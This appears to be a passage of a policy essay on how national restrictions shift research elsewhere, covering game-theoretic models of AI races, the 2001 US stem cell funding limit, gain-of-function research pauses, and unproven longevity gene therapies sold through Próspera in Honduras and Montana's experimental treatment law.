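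Some rules that apply only to the leader increase the global risk. For example, a limit on the danger the leader may create in any month lowers the risk from its own programme from 75% to 65%, but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. A government that assessed the rule only by its effect on domestic companies would think it a success. The global risk rises because the limit slows the leader mainly near the end, when the technology is most dangerous, which gives the follower's less careful programme time to catch up.

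### Competitors and caution

The spread of research can also affect how carefully each participant works. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams that race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

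Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so that each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is the added chance of disaster if the team wins, ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety of one half and five teams choose one fifth, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

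Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e at 0.5, they give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 6 | 5 teams, μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Every team's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

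More competitors usually mean more danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners (a high μ). Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. At this level of enmity, a race between five teams is safer than a race between two only once the risk is down to about 5%, so the exception is of little help in a dangerous race.

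The model also implies that a country helps by dropping out, but helps less when research is spread across more teams. If no team knows any capabilities and μ and e are 1, going from two teams to one removes the danger, while going from five to four lowers it from 80% to 75%. In Gan's model of competing companies, which is built quite differently, danger also rises with the number of competitors. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. Neither model accounts for the usual worry that the most careful competitor will be the one to drop out.

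Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, objected that the model of Armstrong and colleagues is static, because each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to its rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms keep advancing, at growing risk to both, until each decides to stop for good. If the risk is high enough compared with the profit from continuing, each firm wants to stop if the other does too. When each can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race ends at or before a definite point. If each finds out only after a long enough delay, both may race until disaster is certain. The same happens if each strongly suspects that the other would never stop.

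Information about rivals therefore mostly does harm in one model, where knowing how capable a rival is can tempt a team to cut corners. It helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where knowing that a rival has stopped makes it safe to stop. If their model fits countries, as they suggest it may, a visible stop by one country can lead another to stop. The claim that a country cannot influence the others would then be too pessimistic, at least where both countries see the danger as high.

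In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the view of many advocates of racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two countries gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, but a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject these payoffs because even the winner of a race risks losing control of the AI and facing a preventive war. They concede that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but argue that no opponent is certain to, and that a country's own conduct affects what its opponent does.

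### Looser rules and stricter rules

Governments respond to each other's rules as well as to each other's research. They may loosen their rules to attract business, often called a race to the bottom, or copy another country's stricter ones. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold analyse this as a game in which a government sets a rule and companies comply with it, evade it or leave the market. If companies evade the rule, the government can tolerate the evasion or extend its enforcement abroad.

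A country is more likely to loosen its rules when the work can move easily and its products can be sold anywhere, regardless of where the research took place. The same is true when the country gets the jobs and fees while most of the harm falls on others. Clinics that treat foreign patients are a good example, because the patients take any late complications home. Strategic rivalry is another motive. Lancieri and colleagues saw the US government's withdrawal of AI safety measures in January 2025 as an invitation to companies to move to the United States.

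Stricter rules spread when they apply to products sold in a market too valuable for companies to leave. Companies follow the strictest rule everywhere if that costs less than making separate versions, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. Their home governments then have less reason to keep looser rules, since their exporters already meet the stricter ones. Companies may also ask for common rules, as they did with merger reviews, where one country's objection could block a large international deal. The effect is weaker if a company can delay a product in the strict market, as Meta and Apple did with AI models in Europe.

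*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes a trade-off in which differing rules encourage companies to move, while fully separate regimes deprive them of the savings from building one product for everyone. The likely compromise is an agreement among countries with similar interests, though rivalry makes even that difficult.

The terms of an agreement can determine whether countries cooperate. In Jonathan Anomaly's summary of Barrett, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals imposed trade sanctions on countries that stayed out once enough others had joined, so the cost of staying out rose with every new member. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases bound only 38 rich countries and left more than 150 others free to benefit without contributing. Anomaly adds that the treaties were designed differently because ozone-depleting chemicals had cheap, effective substitutes and fossil fuels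 did not, so countries gave up much less by accepting the stricter treaty.

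## What happened when one country restricted biological research

Countries rarely act alone to restrict a promising field of research, so there is little evidence on how much of the work moves elsewhere. The best evidence comes from August 2001, when President George W. Bush limited federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells. Several other countries continued to support the work, and comparable areas of biology faced no new limit. Although nobody designed the decision as a test, it created a natural experiment in which researchers could compare a restricted field with unrestricted ones.

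### The 2001 limit on stem cell money

James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Scientists had to destroy a human embryo to create a new line, a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory. Congress had voted in 1995 to bar federal money for research that created or destroyed embryos, so Thomson relied on funding from a biotechnology company, Geron. The Clinton administration then decided that work on the cells themselves was eligible for federal money, because the cells were not embryos, and it invited grant applications in 2000. The Bush administration put those applications on hold.

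Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, describe the compromise that followed. Scientists could use federal money to study lines that already existed, but not to make or study new ones. Private, state and local money remained unrestricted. The policy allowed the first federal funding for the field, so it was restrictive only compared with what scientists had expected and what some other governments allowed. It still hindered research. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the older lines, which made them of little use for treating patients, and a laboratory that wanted to study new lines had to keep that work physically separate from anything the government paid for.

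To estimate how much stem cell research Americans would have done without the policy, Furman and colleagues counted the papers that cited 16 important stem cell papers from before it, since anyone building on that work would likely cite it. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing chosen genes. That field also grew out of an American breakthrough in 1998, but the US government did not restrict it.

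Let R be the number of citing papers by US authors divided by the number by foreign authors. In essence, the estimate is

effect = (R after ÷ R before, for stem cells) ÷ (R after ÷ R before, for RNA interference) − 1

Suppose R fell from 1 to 0.54 for stem cells and from 1 to 0.9 for RNA interference. The drop for RNA interference would mean that American science was falling behind even without the policy, so the policy would account only for the remaining 40% drop (0.54 ÷ 0.9 = 0.6). The actual calculation was a regression that also adjusted for each paper's age and the year of each citation.

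By this measure, US output ran 35 to 40% below the expected level. The shortfall shrank from about 59% in 2002 and 2003 to 29% from 2004 to 2007, and for 2007 alone it was no longer statistically significant.

The shortfall was already 51% in 2001, which weakens the claim that the policy caused it. Bush announced the limit in August, and Furman and colleagues say a project takes six months to a year from start to publication, so very few of that year's papers can have reflected the announcement. The researchers suggest that the disputed presidential election and the hold on applications had already discouraged scientists. This is plausible, but the election result came only in December 2000, so some of the gap may have had another cause.

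The average shortfall was about 33% at the 25 top-ranked US universities and 46% at other American institutions. After 2003, the top universities recovered almost fully, while the others recovered only partly. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, which few universities could have done. Working with foreign scientists also helped. The number of papers Americans wrote with scientists abroad fell in 2001, but the restriction had no apparent effect on it after that. The number written by Americans alone fell the most.

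### A count that found no overall loss

In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) concluded, more reassuringly, that the policy had no significant overall effect on American output, apart from a lag in the early 2000s. They counted papers in the field instead of citations to its early work, and identified 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010. The US share was 34%, compared with 31% for other stem cell research and 34% for RNA interference.

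State governments replaced much of the missing money. They provided $250 million for this research in 2007, almost three times the $88 million that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, spent on it in 2008. Output rose in the five states that began funding it in 2005 or 2006 and fell in states that never did. California came to account for 30% of publications and Massachusetts 12%.

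However, state money cannot explain how the recovery began. Furman and colleagues date the recovery to 2004, but New Jersey, the first state to award research grants, did so only in December 2005, and the states that funded research did not move ahead of the others until about 2007. Private donors and foreign partners more likely started the recovery, and the states then sustained it.

Scientists' choice of foreign partners is the clearest sign that they were working around the rule. From 2002 to 2010, American embryonic stem cell researchers worked with partners in permissive countries at 3.9 times the rate of partners in restrictive ones. Vakili and colleagues classed 34 countries as permissive and only ten as restrictive, so some imbalance is natural, but the ratio was only 1.5 in the two comparison fields. The policy may also have encouraged rivals. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews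 in China, India and Brazil in which people working in regenerative medicine said that American reluctance had given them an opportunity.

The ten restrictive countries, which included Germany, Italy, France and Japan, had typically gone further than the United States by making at least some research on human embryonic stem cells illegal. They produced 11% of papers on these cells, about three-fifths less than their 28% share of other stem cell papers in the same years. *Countries’ Biomedical Publications and Attraction Scores* reports a similar pattern, with very low scores for research focus on these cells in Italy and Germany and the highest scores in South Korea and Australia.

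A legal prohibition therefore seems to reduce research at home far more than a limit on government funding does. Public opinion probably explains part of the difference, since a country that objects to the work strongly enough to forbid it would do less of it even without a ban. Research also continued under the strict rules. Germany banned creating new lines but allowed research on existing ones, and its scientists helped create lines through foreign collaborations.

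### The part of the field that did move

The US limit applied mainly to the creation of new stem cell lines, so totals for the whole field could hide its effect. To look for that effect, Moon and Cho (2014) sorted 993 papers by subject in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*. The US share of work on deriving new lines fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–2005, while its share of work on turning the cells into particular tissues rose from 25% to 32%. China's and the United Kingdom's shares of the derivation work each rose by about 17 percentage points, and South Korea's rose by eight.

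These percentages come from small numbers. Moon and Cho found only 94 derivation papers over an 11-year period, and the early American share of 25% could have been as few as two papers out of eight. But the decline is in the one subfield the policy singled out, so it is hard to attribute to chance or to a general weakening of American science.

Vakili and colleagues treat the loss as minor because derivation made up less than a tenth of the field. But a count of papers may understate derivation's importance, because the rest of the field depends on the lines it supplies.

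### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the years each study covers. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers from the first five years after Thomson's discovery, about 2% of their total. If Americans had written none of those 42, the US share for the whole period would have been less than one percentage point lower. Even the deepest slump in 2002 and 2003 would therefore not have been visible in their overall figure.

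The studies also define the field differently. Furman and colleagues counted any paper that cited the early work, whether or not its authors used the cells. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) counted only papers that reported experiments with the cells, and credited each to the country of its corresponding author. By that count, the US share was 41% from 2002 to 2006 and 42% from 2007 to 2011. In 2003, when Furman and colleagues found American research at its lowest point, 14 of the 31 experimental papers were credited to the US. Both results could be right if the few laboratories that already had the cells kept working with them while others that might have joined the field stayed out.

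Löser and colleagues also object to RNA interference as a comparison because it needs neither rare cells nor unusual skills and could spread faster. This matters only if the ease of the method helped American laboratories more than foreign ones. Furman and colleagues' own results give a stronger reason for caution. When they compared embryonic stem cell research with other stem cell research, the US fell significantly behind only in 2002 and 2003. They trusted this comparison less because scientists could switch between the two fields. But if Americans had switched from embryonic to other stem cell research, the comparison would have exaggerated the US decline, so the smaller estimate deserves some weight. The policy could have made the estimate too small only if it also set back other stem cell research.

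Research on adult cells reprogrammed by Yamanaka's method provides another comparison, because making these cells destroys no embryos and governments hardly regulated the work. Löser and colleagues report that the US share of papers in this field was 67% in 2008 and 49% in 2011, both well above its share of embryonic research. The two kinds of research need similar skills, so Americans might have produced a larger share of the embryonic work without the limit. However, the limit may also have pushed some of them into reprogramming.

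None of the studies can show how much research the world lost. A country's share can fall because it does less research or because others do more, so shares alone cannot measure leakage. Paper counts also do not capture any delays in treatments or unpublished company research.

The policy kept federal money away from the destruction of further embryos until President Obama reversed it in March 2009. If it was meant to prevent new lines from existing, it failed, because the database that Löser and colleagues kept came to include nearly 1,600 of them.

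### The pause on dangerous virus experiments

A government might reasonably care only about the embryo research its own taxpayers support. This is much less true of gain-of-function research, which in its most controversial form makes a virus more harmful or better at spreading. An accident in any country could start a pandemic that spreads to the others.

In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments meant to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. The decision followed a voluntary pause by bird flu researchers in 2012 and a series of safety failures at federal laboratories. Shea (2014) explained in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, a briefing for Congress, that agencies also told their contractors to stop, but could exempt work that was urgent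 for public health or national security. For research without federal money, the government could only ask scientists to stop.

The pause affected few projects. NIH's infectious disease institute, the main funder, sent letters to at least 14 institutions about 18 grants or contracts, equal to about 2% of the 1,008 grants it issued in fiscal year 2013. Officials hoped to have a new policy within a year, but the pause lasted until 2017.

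Shea warned that the work might move to countries with fewer restrictions. There were so few projects that researchers repeating a study like that of Furman and colleagues would have almost nothing to count, and they would struggle to separate any foreign growth from the general growth of virus research. It is easier to identify who could have taken over the work. Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, used a machine-learning classifier to find about 7,000 papers since 2000 in which scientists had strengthened or weakened a disease-causing organism. Researchers at US institutions contributed to about 53% of them and researchers at Chinese institutions to about 21%.

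These figures cover a much wider field than the pause did. Papers on weakened organisms outnumber those on strengthened ones, and about a quarter of the total concern vaccines. The search missed papers in other languages and unpublished company research, so it probably understates foreign work. Even so, the figures suggest that the United States has more influence over this research than it had over stem cells. If American work made up half of the world total and half of that work moved abroad after a ban, the total would fall by a quarter, which would reduce the risk of an accident but not remove it.

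The research has no obvious point at which a government could block it. According to Schuerger and colleagues, some of it requires only basic laboratory equipment, so controls on advanced gene-editing tools would not stop that work. They add that scientists cannot always predict whether an experiment will strengthen or weaken an organism. A rule that applies before the work begins will therefore miss some dangerous experiments and delay some harmless ones.

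When the three-year pause ended in 2017, the US government replaced it with case-by-case review of the riskiest proposals. According to Reason (2025), an American magazine critical of regulation, the review panel saw only a handful of experiments and let almost all proceed unchanged. The agencies that funded the research decided which proposals the panel would see.

### From a pause to a prohibition

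President Trump's executive order of May 2025 was much broader. NIH ended its support for dangerous gain-of-function projects by foreign institutions in countries that the government considers a concern or that lack adequate oversight, and suspended its support for all other dangerous gain-of-function projects. Both measures included collaborations in which no NIH money was transferred, as the University of Maine told its researchers.

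A permanent policy followed in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for work that aims to produce any of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible organism, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if serious harm to society could result. Work that only might meet this definition can receive funding after a single independent board reviews it, so the agency that wants to fund the project no longer makes the final recommendation. Investigators who fail to report dangerous results can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

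Microbiologists objected to the breadth of the definition. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quoted their professional society, ASM, as warning that the policy would impede the response to future outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead. The policy exempts essential medical products and countermeasures, but much basic research is not yet a product. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspended projects on hold until the agency issued its own requirements, due by mid-November 2026. By then, some scientists would have waited about 18 months.

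The policy states that such research should not take place in the US or abroad under any circumstances, and it encourages other countries to stop. But its only real means of enforcement is US public funding. Stopping all US organisations would take further legislation, according to a footnote. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow the rules, and warns that refusing could count against them if they apply for funding later. Florida has gone further with its own ban.

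In the stem cell case, a national limit on funding did not stop the research, but it changed who paid for it, where it took place, whom Americans worked with and how soon they published. The 2026 policy makes two of these adjustments harder. Scientists cannot use federal money for life-science research in countries of concern, and before they use it in any other foreign country, the funding agency must judge whether local oversight is adequate. An institution that accepts federal life-science money must also report any dangerous gain-of-function work that others pay for, though it need not stop that work. Schuerger and colleagues found that American scientists' most frequent foreign partners were in China. Once the limits on foreign work end those partnerships, Americans will know less about what the Chinese laboratories do and have less say in how safely they do it.

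Funding from other sources may matter more than any of these provisions. Stem cell research attracted money from donors who hoped for cures and states that wanted a new industry. Shea noted that the federal health department paid for most of the virus research, and few private funders have a reason to replace it, so a federal limit probably stops a larger share of that work. Life-extension research is closer to the stem cell case. A government that withdrew its grants would slow many university laboratories but barely affect a privately funded company like Altos Labs.

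## Life-extension treatments offered outside the main regulators' reach

A company that funds its own research on ageing still needs permission to sell what it develops, even though it has no government grant to lose. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives permission only after trials in people, usually in three phases. Phase 1 tests safety in a small group, and the later phases establish a suitable dose and whether the treatment works. According to The New Republic's *The Island Where People Go to Cheat Death*, the process can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and about 90% of drugs fail.

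The FDA approves drugs for particular conditions and does not consider ageing an illness, so it has no established route for a drug that treats ageing itself. Some companies therefore seek approval for a disease that their treatment might also help. Others practise regulatory arbitrage, selling in places whose rules require neither a target disease nor proof that the treatment works.

### How a company sells from Próspera

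The best known of these places is Próspera, a special economic zone on the Honduran island of Roatán. It dates from 2017, and a for-profit company runs it. Zones of this type, known by the Spanish abbreviation ZEDE, have wide powers to set their own rules.

A treatment company first incorporates in Próspera and chooses its regulations. It can adopt common law, the rules of a country in the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) or rules it writes itself. It must then buy insurance, which replaces a regulator's approval. In principle, an insurer has good reason to refuse a dangerous treatment because it would have to pay the claims. But Niklas Anzinger, a German investor who founded a longevity community in the zone, told The New Republic that only one firm sold the policies and that Próspera owned it. The insurer's owner therefore also gains when more companies come.

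The company also needs a clinic. The Global Alliance for Regenerative Medicine (GARM), which sells stem cell treatments on Roatán, has its own review board for trials. Tristan Roberts, who co-founded the gene therapy company Minicircle and has since left, said the board's approval took only weeks. A company can start selling its treatment once it has shown that the treatment is safe, roughly as if an American company could sell after Phase 1.

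Minicircle, a company from Austin, Texas, took this route with a treatment meant to build muscle. It injects plasmids, rings of DNA that carry an extra gene into cells without altering the patient's genome. The gene makes the cells produce follistatin, a protein that suppresses myostatin, which limits muscle growth. Animals born with little or no myostatin grow very large muscles, but researchers have not yet reversed muscle-wasting diseases by suppressing it. Minicircle tested one injection on 43 people and then began selling the treatment at prices from $25,000. Fortune (2023) reported that Minicircle did not charge Bryan Johnson, an American entrepreneur known for trying to slow his own ageing.

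Minicircle's other product raises the level of klotho, a protein that lengthened life in animal studies. In the registry entry for its klotho trial, which appears in DecenTrialz's *Safety and Efficacy of Injectable Klotho Plasmid Gene Therapy in Humans*, the company stated that it would give the injections outside the United States, beyond the FDA's jurisdiction, and carry out only before-and-after assessments inside the country, so it could still recruit Americans at home. Tundra Space's copy of the entry lists a start date of October 2025 and an expected end date of August 2026. Flook (2026) reported in *Unregulated gene therapy for longevity to launch* that by June, Minicircle had already opened a waiting list for customers willing to travel to Honduras, the Bahamas or Panama.

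Unlimited Bio reached the market even faster. It incorporated in April 2024, and its chief executive, Ivan Morgunov, told Pharmaceutical Technology that it had a product on sale within six months. The product was an existing gene therapy that Russia had approved in 2011 for poor blood flow in the legs. It makes cells produce VEGF, a protein that promotes new blood vessels. Unlimited Bio offers it for hair and muscle growth. Morgunov said most of the company's patients came from outside Honduras.

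The company's next trial combines VEGF with follistatin. Morgunov expected to treat the first participants in January 2026 and have results by April, but the company's investor, Immortal Dragons, announced the trial's registration only in March. According to the announcement, *Unlimited Bio Registers First-in-Class Dual Gene Therapy Trial* (2026), about 12 adults aged 45 to 75 will take part. One group will receive a low dose of follistatin gene therapy, the next a higher dose, and the last both follistatin and VEGF. Participants will also take rapamycin for about two months to dampen immune reactions, because the follistatin gene is carried by a modified virus, not a plasmid. Researchers will follow them for 12 months.

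### What buyers can know about the treatments

Minicircle reported good results for follistatin after three months, but had not published the data in a peer-reviewed journal when The New Republic described the trial in 2025. Its co-founder, Mac Davis, said the company had measured bone density, muscle mass and follistatin levels, and that patients gave blood samples near their homes. David Ishee, who had tried follistatin gene therapy independently, found his own measurements too erratic to interpret and suspected that follistatin levels rise and fall naturally. The blogger Scott Alexander, who initially wrote favourably about Próspera, concluded that Minicircle was "either confused or fraudulent."

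A placebo group would help to settle such arguments by showing how much levels fluctuate without treatment. Minicircle has another trial, which combines its two therapies, but Tundra Space's *Safety and Efficacy of Klotho and Follistatin Gene Therapy* lists no placebo for it either. Companies can choose to run stricter trials in Próspera. Klothea Bio (2026) announced one at GARM's clinic for an mRNA-based klotho treatment, in which participants are randomly assigned the treatment or a placebo and neither they nor the researchers know which. Four months later, according to GARM (2026), the clinic gave the same treatment to participants in a luxury programme with 22 attendees.

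| Trial | Participants | Placebo group |
|---|---|---|
| Minicircle, follistatin | 43 | None reported |
| Minicircle, klotho | 24 | None |
| Minicircle, klotho and follistatin | 30 | None |
| Unlimited Bio, follistatin and VEGF | About 12 | None |
| Klothea Bio, klotho | 21 | 7 people |

The five trials together have room for about 130 people, compared with 3,000 in the planned metformin trial. Small trials can easily miss serious harm. If a treatment seriously harms one patient in 50, there is a 42% chance that nobody in a trial of 43 people will be seriously harmed (0.98^43). Follow-up is also short, and some harms take years to appear. According to BioNews, Christopher Gyngell, an ethicist at the University of Melbourne, told New Scientist that a gene therapy which keeps producing a protein might cause serious problems after perhaps five years. He added that people have died even in rigorous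 gene therapy trials.

Few harms are known from the treatments sold on Roatán. Davis, who took the klotho therapy, had dizzy spells and felt that time was passing more slowly, but said the dizziness later stopped and time felt almost normal again. An earlier offshore experiment went worse. In 2016, the company Rational Vaccines took 20 people with herpes to St Kitts to try an experimental vaccine, and three later sued over adverse effects. The small number of known harms is weak evidence of safety, because patients go home after treatment and nobody independent has to monitor them. MIT Technology Review raised the same concern about Libella, an earlier company whose overseas anti-ageing gene therapy cost $1 million and had a proposed observation period of ten days.

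### The Honduran case against the zone

Honduras has since withdrawn the zone's legal basis. Congress repealed the ZEDE law in 2022, and in September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled such zones unconstitutional. The judges were unanimous on this, but according to El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*, they voted eight to seven to apply the ruling from the zones' creation.

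La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal* reported in October 2026 that companies in the zone were still operating, but without the legal framework that drew them there. Próspera has taken Honduras to international arbitration. La Prensa puts the possible bill at about $1.63 billion, while The New Republic earlier reported a claim of $10.78 billion. The Honduran authorities have become more aggressive. In September 2026, the attorney general filed a criminal complaint accusing two Próspera officials of treason and usurping public functions. El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* reports that the company proposed talks the next day. In October, the attorney general said he would listen but had to enforce the ruling. *Próspera Under Attack*, published in the American political operative Roger Stone's newsletter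 Stone Cold Truth, which supports the zone, reported that Roatán's local government had also declared 267 businesses there illegal.

So far, this pressure has done more to deter newcomers than to stop sales. In March 2026, 18 months after the ruling, GARM (2026) announced that it was adding klotho to its treatments. But companies had completed only two trials in the zone by March 2025. Anzinger blamed the political situation, since investors were unlikely to pay for new clinics and laboratories without legal stability.

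A company that needs a clinic only for an afternoon can relocate more easily than one that has built a laboratory. Davis had planned to run the klotho trial in Próspera, but said in 2025 that it would take place in the Bahamas, where a new law provides for longevity treatments. The New Republic cites a 2022 report that counted 82 special economic zones trying to attract genetic engineering startups. Honduras can decide what happens on Roatán, but if it closed the clinic, buyers could go elsewhere.

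### Montana builds its own route

Anzinger has turned to the United States. In MIT Technology Review's *Montana’s plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward*, he said that Montana was a better model than Próspera because it built on existing rules. Those rules began with a 2015 "right-to-try" law, which let terminally ill people take drugs that had passed Phase 1 and were still in trials. In 2023, the state removed the requirement of terminal illness. In 2025, the legislature narrowly passed Senate Bill 535, which let clinics be licensed as experimental treatment centres. *Montana’s Right-to-Try Law Enters a New Phase* quotes Anzinger as saying that longevity advocates strongly influenced the system, and that a patient does not need a defined disease, which matters because ageing is not classified as one.

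The state health department's rules took effect on 25 July 2026. A drug must have completed Phase 1 trials or have similar evidence of safety. The company pays $12,500 for a private review board to assess it, and if the board approves, a licensed centre can offer the drug. Patients must first consider FDA-approved alternatives, obtain a practitioner's recommendation and give informed consent. The company can charge any price. The draft rules, as summarised by the legal news service Mondaq, also required the patient agreement to include the state's provisions on immunity from lawsuits. Inc. Russia reports that centres must notify the state of serious adverse events within five days.

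A Phase 1 trial sometimes includes as few as ten healthy people. By the same calculation, a trial of that size has an 82% chance of missing a harm that affects one patient in 50. The board's judgement therefore matters a great deal, especially since it can ask for more evidence than the minimum.

Montana's first board has five members, including Matt Kaeberlein, who has studied rapamycin and long criticised unproven longevity treatments; Felipe Sierra, who formerly led research on the biology of ageing at the National Institute on Aging; and Jessica Flanigan, a philosopher who argues for a right to self-medicate. A company under Anzinger's organisation, Infinita, runs the board and pays its members a flat fee from the application charges. Members must have no financial or personal interest in the centres they review, and Anzinger says their decisions are independent.

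But other groups may set up their own boards. If several compete for fees, a company whose drug one board rejects might find another that accepts it, which would recreate within Montana the problem that exists between countries. Science-Based Medicine, a blog that campaigns against unproven treatments, asked what would stop sellers from creating friendly boards. Only one board exists so far, so no company has yet been able to turn to a second.

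The first two applications were for drugs against nerve damage and hearing loss, not ageing. Anzinger was surprised by how much interest came from companies working on cancer and brain diseases. MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026) reported the first approval on 8 September, less than seven weeks after the rules took effect. Anzinger expected at least ten submissions over the following year. Patients could not start treatment immediately after approval because the first clinic was likely to open only around the end of 2026.

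A state cannot change federal law, however. Duane Morris' *Montana Set to Become a "Wild West" Hub for Experimental Medical Treatments* (2025) notes that federal law generally prohibits access to investigational drugs the FDA has not approved. One exception, expanded access, lets seriously ill people apply for such drugs through the FDA. Another, the Right to Try Act of 2018, covers people with life-threatening conditions who have exhausted approved treatments and cannot join a trial. Neither exception covers healthy people who want to live longer.

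A company could also break federal law by shipping an unapproved drug into Montana, where few of these drugs are likely to be made. According to a law firm's August 2026 analysis on Mondaq, it was still unclear whether federal law overrides Montana's and whether the FDA would try to enforce federal law there. Many states have allowed cannabis sales for years despite a federal ban, so this kind of conflict can last as long as the federal government tolerates it. The FDA has not said what it will do, and its spokesperson told MIT Technology Review only that the agency does not comment on state legislation.

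### What the FDA still controls

The uncertainty has already kept at least one company away. Thomas Joudinaud, head of the French company Ceres Brain Therapeutics, thought Montana's system would suit his drug, and a patient had asked for it. But he would not apply for now because he feared an accident there could damage the company's standing with the FDA. Chris Robertson, a health law specialist at Boston University, warned that even a promise from the agency might not hold under a new president.

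FDA approval lets a company sell throughout the United States, including to patients whose insurers would not pay for an unapproved treatment. Companies in Próspera can sell only to people who can pay out of pocket. At $25,000 per injection, Minicircle would need 5,200 customers to take in the $130 million that NewLimit, a cell-rejuvenation company, raised from investors in a single round. So it makes sense that Minicircle still plans to submit its data to the FDA, even though it does not need the agency's permission to sell on Roatán. Anzinger said investors might be waiting to see how the FDA responds.

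Large drug companies often use results from trials abroad to seek FDA approval, so the location alone does not rule out Próspera's data, though the design of the trials may. Immortal Dragons says the results of Unlimited Bio's trial can support later applications to regulators, but Morgunov told Pharmaceutical Technology that he did not believe American or European regulators would approve the treatments on data from Próspera. Ethan Perlstein, the founder of a rare-disease company, visited the zone to explore running small trials there and decided against them for the same reason.

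Life Biosciences chose to work with the FDA from the start. In January 2026, the agency cleared the company to test ER-100, the eye treatment that uses three of Yamanaka's genes, in a Phase 1 trial, but not to sell it. The company had first tested the treatment in monkeys with an eye injury like NAION, in which optic nerve damage causes sudden vision loss. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *As billionaires chase immortality, this startup cofounded by a Harvard genetics professor* that the company has fewer than 20 staff. A small company can evidently reach a human trial through the FDA, though it is likely to need much more money for the later phases.

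Because Life Biosciences chose an eye disease, the FDA could assess the treatment on familiar terms, by whether it safely restores some sight. The lack of a category for ageing influenced what the company would study, though it did not keep the company out. Doctors inject the drug into the eye, so it will not rejuvenate other organs such as the liver, and the company would need separate trials for each further disease. Unlimited Bio, by contrast, chose Próspera because it wanted to treat healthy people. Had it applied to the FDA, it would have had to find a disease for its combination of therapies to treat, or persuade the agency that slower ageing is a benefit that justifies approval.

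If regulators recognised a category for ageing, some of these companies would probably come back, but others would still have to prove that their treatments work. Y. Tony Yang, a health policy professor at George Washington University, argued that many of the treatments went to Próspera because they could not pass ordinary trials. Scientists also disagree about whether the category would make sense. Lubor Gaal, an executive at a company developing RNA drugs, told Pharmaceutical Technology that "Age is not a disease". Others in the field think ageing involves too many processes to treat as a single condition. The planners of the metformin trial tried to avoid this disagreement. They planned to measure whether a drug delays several diseases at once, which regulators could accept without deciding how to define ageing.

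### Faster access or better evidence

Defenders of these routes think regulators give too much weight to deaths from harmful drugs and too little to deaths from delayed approval. Flanigan calls the people who died waiting for a drug's approval an "invisible graveyard". A regulator that approves a harmful drug is likely to face public anger, but few people notice the patients a delayed drug would have saved. Anzinger points out that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research has halved about every nine years since 1950. He accepts that companies should show their treatments work, but thinks they can do so after sales begin. Flanigan adds that doctors already prescribe approved drugs for uses no regulator has assessed, and argues that people who may refuse a treatment should also be free to take one.

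People will also buy unproven treatments whether or not their own government allows it. Kaeberlein joined Montana's board because he hoped for a middle ground between foreign clinics and a slow federal system, with independent review and proper records. The rules partly support that hope. Mondaq's summary described their adverse-event reporting requirement as stricter than that of the FDA's expanded access programme. Stanley Kim, whose company WinSanTor is developing the drug for nerve damage, said that some people who wrote to him were in such pain that they were suicidal. He planned to sell the drug at cost while ordinary trials continued, and to collect data that might speed up approval.

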